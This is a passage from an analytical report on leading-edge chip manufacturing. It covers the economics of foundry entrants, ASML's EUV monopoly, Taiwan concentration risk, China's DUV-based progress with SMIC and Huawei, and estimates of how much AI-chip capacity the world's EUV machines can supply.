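The forecast also used the node name as a stand-in for transistor size, but imec's roadmap still has gates about 42 nm apart at the "0.7 nm" node.

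## Why can so few companies make leading-edge chips?

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel sold 2 nm-class chips in 2026. TSMC dominates advanced production, and all three companies buy their EUV machines from ASML, the only supplier. A new competitor has to spend tens of billions of dollars before it sells a chip. Its first wafers will contain more defects than TSMC's, so each working die costs more.

### What the market shares measure

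Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced-node manufacturing capacity at about 90%. The figure comes from industry analysts, who may be including 7 nm factories, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 85% to 95% at 5 nm and below. Its estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. If TSMC's share is 90%, that leaves about 32,000 wafers a month for all other companies combined, with a range of 15,000 to 51,000 for shares between 95% and 85%.

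TSMC's share of foundry revenue is lower because that revenue includes chips from every node, old and new. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue and Samsung 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung's share had been 7.1% two quarters earlier.

Foundry revenue figures leave out most of what Intel makes, because Intel's factories mainly supply Intel. The factories brought in $5.8 billion that quarter, more than Samsung's foundry, but only $293 million came from outside customers and the rest came from Intel's own product divisions, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026).

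### The cost of a factory and a node

TSMC plans to invest about $17 billion to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto, Japan, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). TSMC takes in that much revenue in less than six weeks. Samsung's foundry would need about 16 months to bring in the same amount, and Intel would need more than 14 years from outside customers alone.

EUV machines make up a fairly small part of the cost of a leading-edge factory. A factory that starts 50,000 N3E wafers a month needs at least six, which cost about $1.1 billion in total. It also needs a huge cleanroom and hundreds of other machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

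Developing the process is a separate expense that doesn't depend on how many wafers the foundry later sells. TSMC spent more than $6 billion on research and development in 2024, though this covered several nodes.

Suppose a node costs $10 billion to develop, and a factory for 50,000 wafers a month costs $20 billion. A foundry wants to recover both sums within five years:

- An established foundry sells 1.25 million wafers a year from several full factories, slightly less than TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025. Development costs it $1,600 per wafer and the factory $6,700, or $8,300 in total.
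- An entrant has one factory and sells 20,000 wafers a month. Development costs it $8,300 per wafer and the factory $16,700, or $25,000 in total.

Epoch AI estimates that a 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000. At that price, the entrant would lose money on every wafer, even before paying for staff, materials and electricity.

### Why defects cost an entrant more

Customers care about the price of a working die, which depends on yield as well as the wafer price. The table below applies the simple yield model from earlier to a die of 1 square cm, roughly the size of a phone processor, and to an AI die at the reticle limit. It assumes a wafer price of $20,000. A wafer holds about 640 of the small dies or 64 of the large ones.

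| Fatal defects per square cm | Working small dies | Price of each | Working AI dies | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 579 | $35 | 27 | $740 |
| 0.2 | 524 | $38 | 11 or 12 | $1,740 |
| 0.4 | 429 | $47 | 2 | $9,700 |

Quadrupling the defects raises the price of the small die by about a third but makes the AI die 13 times as expensive. Spare units would narrow the gap.

A foundry with 0.2 defects per square cm would have to cut its wafer price to about $8,500 to match the $740 AI die, but the entrant in the example has already spent $25,000 per wafer on its factory and process.

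This is one reason new processes usually start with small chips. Samsung's first 2 nm product was a phone processor, the Exynos 2600, and Intel started 18A with a laptop processor, Panther Lake. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both reached the market before TSMC's first 2 nm chip. Apple is usually TSMC's large early customer. SemiAnalysis expects Apple to account for 67% of TSMC's A14 node, Apple's highest share since N3.

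### How volume improves yield

Foundries reduce defects by studying the dies that fail. Engineers map where the failures occur on each wafer and look for a machine or step that the affected wafers have in common. They then make a change, but it can take three months for a new wafer to go through the whole process.

Small faults are hard to find without a lot of data. Suppose two etching machines do the same job, but dies from one have a yield of 50% and dies from the other 49.8%. Engineers would need about 500,000 dies from each machine to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't chance, or about 15,600 wafers in total at 64 dies per wafer. A foundry that finishes 50,000 wafers a month has enough data in nine days, while one that finishes 3,000 needs five months. Inspecting wafers between steps reveals larger faults much sooner, but a hundred faults as small as this one would together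 lower yield by 20 percentage points.

Costs can fall quickly as production grows, as they have with Intel's 18A process. Output rose more than 50% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. By July, Intel had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake product by about half since the start of the year, and it expected a further 20% reduction by December. Intel attributed lower wafer costs to better yields, faster production and larger volumes.

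Intel could do this without outside customers because it sells enough processors to fill a production line, but it has still been expensive. Its foundry business lost $10.32 billion in 2025, according to *Intel to Make Terafab Chips for Tesla, SpaceX & xAI* (2026), and another $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026).

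### Why customers rarely switch

A chip designer who switches foundries must redo most of the physical design and buy new masks, because each foundry's process is different. Each foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules for drawing circuits and models of how the foundry's transistors and wires will behave. Designers also rely on ready-made circuits, such as memory and links to other chips, that engineers have adapted to that foundry's process.

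Customers therefore have to commit long before they know what yield they will get. Intel had finished an early version (0.5) of the 14A PDK by July 2026 and planned to release version 0.9 in October, but high-volume production isn't due until 2028. Intel designed 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, to be compatible with 18A designs so that customers wouldn't have to start again.

Large customers also reserve capacity years ahead, and some pay deposits. These commitments make it safer for TSMC to build factories, while an entrant has to build first and hope that customers follow. But once reservations fill TSMC's capacity, they can push other customers towards rivals. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had outstripped what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

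### How ASML became the only EUV supplier

In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium called EUV LLC to pay for research at three US national laboratories. Nikon and Canon, which then led the lithography market, did not join, partly because US officials did not want to share the research with Japanese competitors. ASML joined in 1999 and in 2001 bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that also had access to the consortium's work.

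Canon gave up on EUV early. Nikon built an experimental machine in the late 2000s, but stopped before it had a product to sell. EUV light sources were still too weak for production, and immersion machines kept improving.

ASML's customers helped pay for the remaining work. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of the company for about €3.9 billion and contribute another €1.4 billion to its research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which was developing the light source.

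ASML depends on a single supplier, ZEISS, for its mirrors. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of ZEISS's semiconductor business, and it helped fund the optics for High-NA machines. A competitor would need its own source of equally precise mirrors and would have to recover its costs in a market of only a few dozen machines a year.

Relying on one company is risky when demand jumps. At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of its customers' demand, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML has since expanded.

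### Samsung and Intel

| | Process | Customers | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2 nm | Samsung's phone business and others | under way |
| Intel | 18A and 18A-P | Intel, plus one unnamed company for 18A-P | 18A under way |
| Intel | 14A | Intel, with Terafab as a licensee | planned for 2028 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | none committed to large volumes by July 2026 | planned for 2027 |
| Terafab | Intel 14A | Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI | planned for late 2028 |

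Samsung has the factories, the EUV machines and a 2 nm product, but it needs more customers. Tesla has chosen Samsung to make its AI6 processor, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic is also turning to a Samsung 2 nm chip. According to DRAMeXchange, 2 nm products and base dies for Samsung's HBM4 memory helped its foundry return to profit in late 2025. Farooqui (2026), in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*, describes significant new orders but reports that Samsung's foundry revenue is still far below TSMC's.

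Wei said TSMC's Korean rival had set a goal of catching up within ten years, as it had 20 years ago, and called the goal "totally a pipe dream". He has an interest in dismissing a competitor, but Samsung's falling market share supports him for now.

Intel has made more visible progress. In November 2026, it announced its first outside customer for the 18A family (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The unnamed customer will use 18A-P. Intel also hasn't disclosed the volume or production date, so the deal could be anything from a small trial to a major order (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). Apple may also use Intel for some chips, following White House pressure during tariff negotiations, according to a report cited in iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026).

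Intel plans to start risk production (a trial stage before full production) of its own 14A chips in the second half of 2027. It is spending more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

Wei takes Intel more seriously, calling it a "formidable competitor" in TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). For AI, the main uncertainty is whether Intel can make very large dies at a competitive cost, and a good yield on laptop chips is only weak evidence that it can. Intel may help sooner with packaging. Microsoft has said it will use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, for its own chip designs.

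### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus, founded in Japan in 2022 with government support, is trying to enter the market at 2 nm with technology from IBM. It has one factory, in Hokkaido, with working EUV equipment and a prototype transistor. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers in July but none committed to large volumes. Rapidus has no products of its own to fill the factory, so it will struggle to improve its yield until it gets firm orders.

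Terafab, which Elon Musk announced in March 2026, would start with plenty of demand because it is meant to supply his own companies. Musk complained that existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly. Intel joined the project in April. Musk wants to produce logic and memory chips and do advanced packaging at the same site, in Grimes County, Texas.

The announced budget has varied. A public notice in May listed $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with later phases (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). In August, the Office of the Texas Governor put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion (*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026).

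Musk's goal is to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power. The research firm Bernstein estimated that this would take $5–13 trillion of investment, according to a report reposted on SemiWiki. At the same cost per gigawatt, even $119 billion would pay for only enough capacity to make 9–24 gigawatts of chips a year, or 1–2% of the goal.

Terafab's long-term target is 1 million wafers a month after 2032, 700,000 of them for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. If the other 300,000 are logic wafers, Terafab's logic output would nearly match TSMC's combined 3 nm and 5 nm output at the end of 2025, which was about 325,000 wafers a month by Epoch AI's estimates.

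Terafab's schedule also looks unrealistic. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist* describes an earlier plan for a trial run of 3,000 wafers a month in 2029. By October 2026, the target was volume production in late 2028, which Musk himself called "very aggressive," according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

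Terafab's first EUV machine may arrive in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. That leaves 12 to 18 months before the target date. If the machine worked from the day it arrived and each round of improvements took three months, engineers would have time for at most four to six rounds. Intel, which developed the 14A process, plans to ramp it up only in 2028.

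HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team will build and run the factory. A licence would save years of development, but the team would still have to learn to get good yields. Terafab has also held talks with TSMC, which won't license its technology but might help build and maintain the factory in exchange for renting some of its capacity. Terafab will probably add little to AI chip supply before 2029, and Musk's companies would have first claim on its output.

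### The risk of relying on Taiwan

TSMC makes its 3 nm and 2 nm chips in Taiwan, about 100 miles from mainland China. By Epoch AI's estimates, Taiwan had around 90% of the world's 3 nm capacity in 2025. War or a blockade could stop production for months or years. Earthquakes are also a danger, although TSMC has recovered quickly from recent ones. After a major one in April 2024, it restored more than 70% of its equipment within ten hours.

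TSMC's factories abroad have so far reduced the risk only slightly. Its first Arizona factory uses N4P, which is closely related to the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That factory reached a 92% yield and made a profit in 2025, according to PolicyRisk, although a yield figure means little without the die size. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips in Arizona from 2027. In Kumamoto, it makes much older kinds of chips and has not begun its planned 3 nm production.

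Dies made in Arizona also need packaging, and TSMC does most of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan. Losing access to Taiwan could therefore stop production of most high-end AI accelerators, even if the Arizona factory kept running.

Existing stocks of AI chips would not last long. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held finished goods that had cost $8.8 billion to make. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory. If the same share applies to finished goods, Nvidia held $6–7 billion of finished GPUs. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about $53 billion worth of chip components in 2025, or about $1 billion a week. Nvidia's finished GPUs therefore equaled six or seven weeks of the four companies' production at the 2025 rate.

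Without Taiwan's foundries, AI companies could keep using the chips they already had but could add very few new ones. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that permanently replacing those foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Their estimate covered all kinds of chips, and TSMC's most advanced factories have since become larger and more expensive. Intel has spent nearly $100 billion on factories and equipment in the United States since 2021, but TSMC still has about 90% of advanced capacity.

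## How far can China get without EUV machines?

No Chinese company has been able to buy an EUV machine, so China is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether advanced AI chips can be made without one. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has used DUV multi-patterning to reach about half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm process. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The lack of EUV explains only part of that gap, because memory supply, rather than logic wafer supply, currently limits Huawei's production.

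### What ASML may sell to China

ASML needs a Dutch export licence for its more capable machines:

| Machine | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV, all models | Licence required. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China |
| DUV immersion, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence required since September 2023 |
| DUV immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | US restrictions from October 2023, Dutch licence required since 7 September 2024 |

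Jurisdiction over the two older immersion models was disputed. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) explains that the United States restricted them on its own, arguing that they contain some American parts. It relied on section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations, which can apply to foreign-made lithography machines however small their American content. The rule does not apply when the exporting country has its own control. Once the Dutch government added both models to its list, ASML could apply for export licenses to the Netherlands instead of the United States, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

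Despite licence requirements, ASML can still ship immersion machines to parts of the Chinese market, and the Dutch government lets it repair machines already there (Bits&Chips, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025 (TrendForce, *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing*, 2026).

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would close much of this gap. It would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and further restrict servicing, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Allies would have 150 days to match the US rules. Supporters have tied the act to the annual US defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and needed changes first. It may therefore be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S.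 law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### What SMIC has made with DUV

In September 2023 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a 7 nm-class processor that SMIC had made without EUV. Few people outside China had expected SMIC to produce such a chip in volume so soon. SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025. TechInsights described the process as 5 nm-class but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

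Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise transistor density by about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, and TSMC to keep a roughly twofold density lead by moving to new nodes.

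SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside figures vary widely. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year. That is weak evidence about SMIC's yields, because many of those chips contained dies from TSMC. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70% for a phone processor of 137 square mm, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, 18% of the 665 square mm dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip would work.

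Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square mm each, 40% smaller than before. At the same defect density, 35% of these dies would work, twice the yield of the larger ones. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason Huawei made the dies smaller.

These yields can also be used to estimate roughly how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, or 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of that size. If 35% work, Huawei needs about 3,500 wafers a month. With the lower defect rate implied by a 40% yield on the older, larger die, it needs about 2,200 a month.

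Huawei's phones probably use more wafers than its AI chips. Making 30 million phones a year, each with a 137 square mm processor, would take nearly 8,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. SMIC must already have roughly that much capacity, so Huawei could make more AI chips by making fewer phones. Phones and AI chips together would still take only about 4% as many wafers as TSMC produced at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025.

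### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory and is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
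| Compute dies | two, 665 square mm each | two, 400 square mm each | two, 400 square mm each | one, 814 square mm | two, near the reticle limit |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | about 5 |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s | – | 2 | 2 | – | 13.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

Huawei's 950DT has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It compares better on memory. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

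The B300's 6.75-fold lead over the 950 in 4-bit speed comes mostly from factors other than transistor density. The B300 has twice as much compute silicon, and Nvidia makes it on a 5 nm-class process with about 130 million transistors per square millimetre, only 15% more than N+3 can fit. Together these account for a 2.3-fold lead, and the remaining factor of 2.9 comes from design, clock speed and power. Lithography also contributes indirectly, since Huawei would probably use larger dies if SMIC's yields were better.

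Transistor density matters more for Nvidia's Rubin. It runs at 35 petaFLOP/s, 17.5 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and TSMC's denser process accounts for a factor of about two in that gap.

### How much AI compute China produces

Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, counting a chip with half the speed of an H100 as half an H100. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of the estimates that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

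Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, so China's total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the combined output of China and Nvidia. China's share of world output is lower still, because Google, Amazon and AMD also design large numbers of AI chips.

Memory determines how many of these chips Huawei can finish:

| Source of the memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
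|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | about 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | about 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | about 40,000 |

The chip counts are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the smuggling figures are especially speculative. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend much more on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which only recently began producing HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also predicted that HBM would become Huawei's bottleneck.

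Huawei's past chip output overstates what China can make alone. A teardown of Huawei's 910C AI chip found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, despite US export controls.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11-fold as CXMT expands, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to ninefold. The total gap would still be about 100-fold, but Huawei's weaker logic chips would by then contribute almost as much to it as its shortage of memory.

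Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make chips equal to 12–18 million H100s a year. Its output would be much larger than before, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide separate evidence of how many Ascend chips are in use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China.

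The amount of heat that rooftop cooling units can remove indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings were estimated to have enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three appeared to be running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fan blades had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were moving.

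The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C AI chips. Together, they would provide only about 60% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

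Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the work it can do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing equipment's power use at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's figures for a Rubin data centre work out at 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Horinger needs at least five times as much power for the same rated speed, although this compares one of Huawei's older chips with Nvidia's newest.

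### Is the gap widening?

On paper, Nvidia's lead over Huawei is growing. Epoch AI expects its lead in speed per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's total output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei doubles the number of chips it makes each year. The projection assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, so analysts may underestimate its volumes again.

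The lack of EUV keeps Huawei behind Nvidia, but it doesn't explain why the gap is growing, since TSMC's density lead is expected to stay at about twofold. Nvidia is also gaining from larger packages, faster memory and better designs. In 2028, Nvidia is expected to start stacking logic dies on a 1.6 nm-class process, which would make Huawei's density disadvantage harder to overcome.

Without EUV, Huawei gets more computing power by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and has almost twice the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Global Neighbours' *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*. A newer system can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes this as a "group army" strategy that relies less on advanced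 manufacturing.

At full size, that system has the same 4-bit speed as about 470 Rubins, or six to seven Nvidia racks. It may be harder to use efficiently, because data travelling between distant Ascends shares links that may be congested, whereas all 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this matters. Huawei's software is also less mature, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run on Ascends.

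Chinese developers are nevertheless placing large orders. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger does now, but they are half of all the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Cheap, plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips. Even at Horinger's rate of power use per chip, all the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would use less than 2 gigawatts. The argument that China can compensate by using more chips is weaker, because connecting more chips requires more HBM, which Huawei doesn't have.

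Huawei also hopes to increase density by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first folded phone processor, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area and uses 41% less power. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding the dies. But an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. Huawei doesn't plan to release a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030.

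### China's own lithography machines

China has begun making immersion DUV machines. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five in 2026, and a factory has started testing them for 28 nm production. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that the company plans to make about 20 in 2027. That is far fewer than the 95 DUV systems China imported in 2025. The new machines would also need very accurate overlay before SMIC could use them for multi-patterning at 7 nm.

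A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and uses parts from older ASML machines. It had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026) still described it as a prototype that had not produced any chips.

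In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. A production machine needs much more than a working source:

| Requirement | ASML's production machines | What is known about China's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Source power | up to 600 watts | about 15 watts |
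| Reliability | long periods of factory use | more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to Langdao |
| Mirrors | made by ZEISS | the prototype's optics need significant refinement |
| Alignment between machines | within 0.9 nm | no published result |
| Masks and resists | in volume production | no published result for a complete Chinese process |
| Output | 220 wafers an hour | no working chips reported |

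The figure for continuous running comes from *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes could not confirm that the model on display was the one described in the company's specifications.

Low source power alone would sharply reduce an EUV machine's output. If a 15-watt source replaced the 250-watt one in ASML's NXE:3400C, the machine would expose only about 13 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm², down from 135. Even if the machines never stopped, a factory starting 50,000 N3E wafers a month would need more than 100 of these 15-watt machines, compared with about six of ASML's current model.

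Forecasts of when China will have a usable EUV machine differ by years. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but they considered 2030 more realistic. Langdao's staff expect mass production of the light source alone to take three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. These forecasts refer to different milestones, since a prototype could make a few working chips long before a factory could rely on it.

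## How many AI chips can the world's EUV machines make?

In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that by 2030 the world's EUV machines could supply 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Actual output depends heavily on how fast the machines run and how much of their time goes to other products. ASML has since raised its production plans, and applying the same method to them gives about 215 gigawatts a year, or nearly 300 if newer machines also run faster.

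### From one gigawatt to 3.5 machines

Patel estimated that making enough Nvidia Rubin chips for a data centre that draws one gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. He then counted EUV passes. A pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. The 3 nm wafers have about 20 EUV layers each, so they need 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

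Patel didn't break down the other 900,000 passes. If each 5 nm wafer needs 14 passes, those wafers account for 84,000, which leaves about 816,000 for DRAM, or nearly five per DRAM wafer. On these figures, memory uses about 40% of the EUV time needed for each gigawatt.

Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes a year

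2,000,000 / 590,000 = 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which he rounded to 3.5

He estimated that 250 to 300 EUV machines were already in use. He expected ASML to ship about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, or 26% of Patel's total, which Patel found reasonable. He expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. Making enough Rubin chips to fill all of that capacity would take about 70 EUV machines a full year, or roughly a quarter of today's fleet.

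### How fast do the machines really run?

ASML rates its current low-NA machine at 220 wafers an hour, nearly three times Patel's figure. Patel said he was leaving out improvements in throughput to keep things simple, but he didn't explain why he chose 75. The choice matters a great deal, because doubling the speed halves the number of machines needed:

| Wafers per hour | Passes per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
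|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.59 million | 3.4 | 207 |
| 150 | 1.18 million | 1.7 | 414 |
| 220 | 1.73 million | 1.2 | 607 |

Some of the gap must be real, because the fleet includes older, slower machines and foundries often use a higher dose than the 30 mJ/cm² behind ASML's rating. But dose alone is unlikely to explain it. Even if the current model spent all its time exposing wafers, the dose would have to reach 88 mJ/cm² to slow it to 75 wafers an hour. Machines presumably also lose time waiting for wafers, changing masks and running tests.

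TSMC's output provides a rough check on Patel's figure of 590,000 passes per machine per year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC made about 1.3 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.1 million at 5 nm in 2025. At 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer, that is about 55 million passes. If TSMC still owned 56% of the world's EUV machines, as it did in 2023, it had about 150 of them, and each averaged around 370,000 passes a year, well below Patel's figure.

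The true average was probably higher, because TSMC also used some of those machines for research and other nodes, and some arrived during the year. Still, the check provides no evidence that 75 wafers an hour is much too low for the existing fleet. ASML's ratings seem to be a poor guide to a machine's output at a foundry over a whole year.

### How many passes does a gigawatt need?

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm looks high. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, so a one-gigawatt data centre would hold 400,000. At 19 Rubins per wafer, as in the earlier example, the GPUs would take about 21,000 wafers, less than half of Patel's figure. The rest may be for the processors and network switches used with the GPUs, or Patel may be assuming a much lower yield.

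The number of EUV passes per wafer, however, is likely to rise. In the earlier example of a process with 20 EUV layers, exposing half of them twice raised the total to 30 passes. DRAM makers are also using more EUV, and ASML (2026) said in its July investor call that these companies were increasingly replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures.

| Assumption | Passes per gigawatt | Machines per gigawatt at 75 wafers an hour |
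|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 2.0 million | 3.4 |
| 35,000 wafers at 3 nm instead of 55,000 | 1.6 million | 2.7 |
| 30 passes per leading-edge logic wafer instead of 20 | 2.6 million | 4.3 |
| 8 passes per DRAM wafer instead of about 5 | 2.5 million | 4.3 |
| Both increases in passes | 3.1 million | 5.2 |

The uncertainty about speed matters more than any of these changes. But if passes per wafer rise for both logic and memory, a gigawatt will need about 50% more machine time than Patel assumed.

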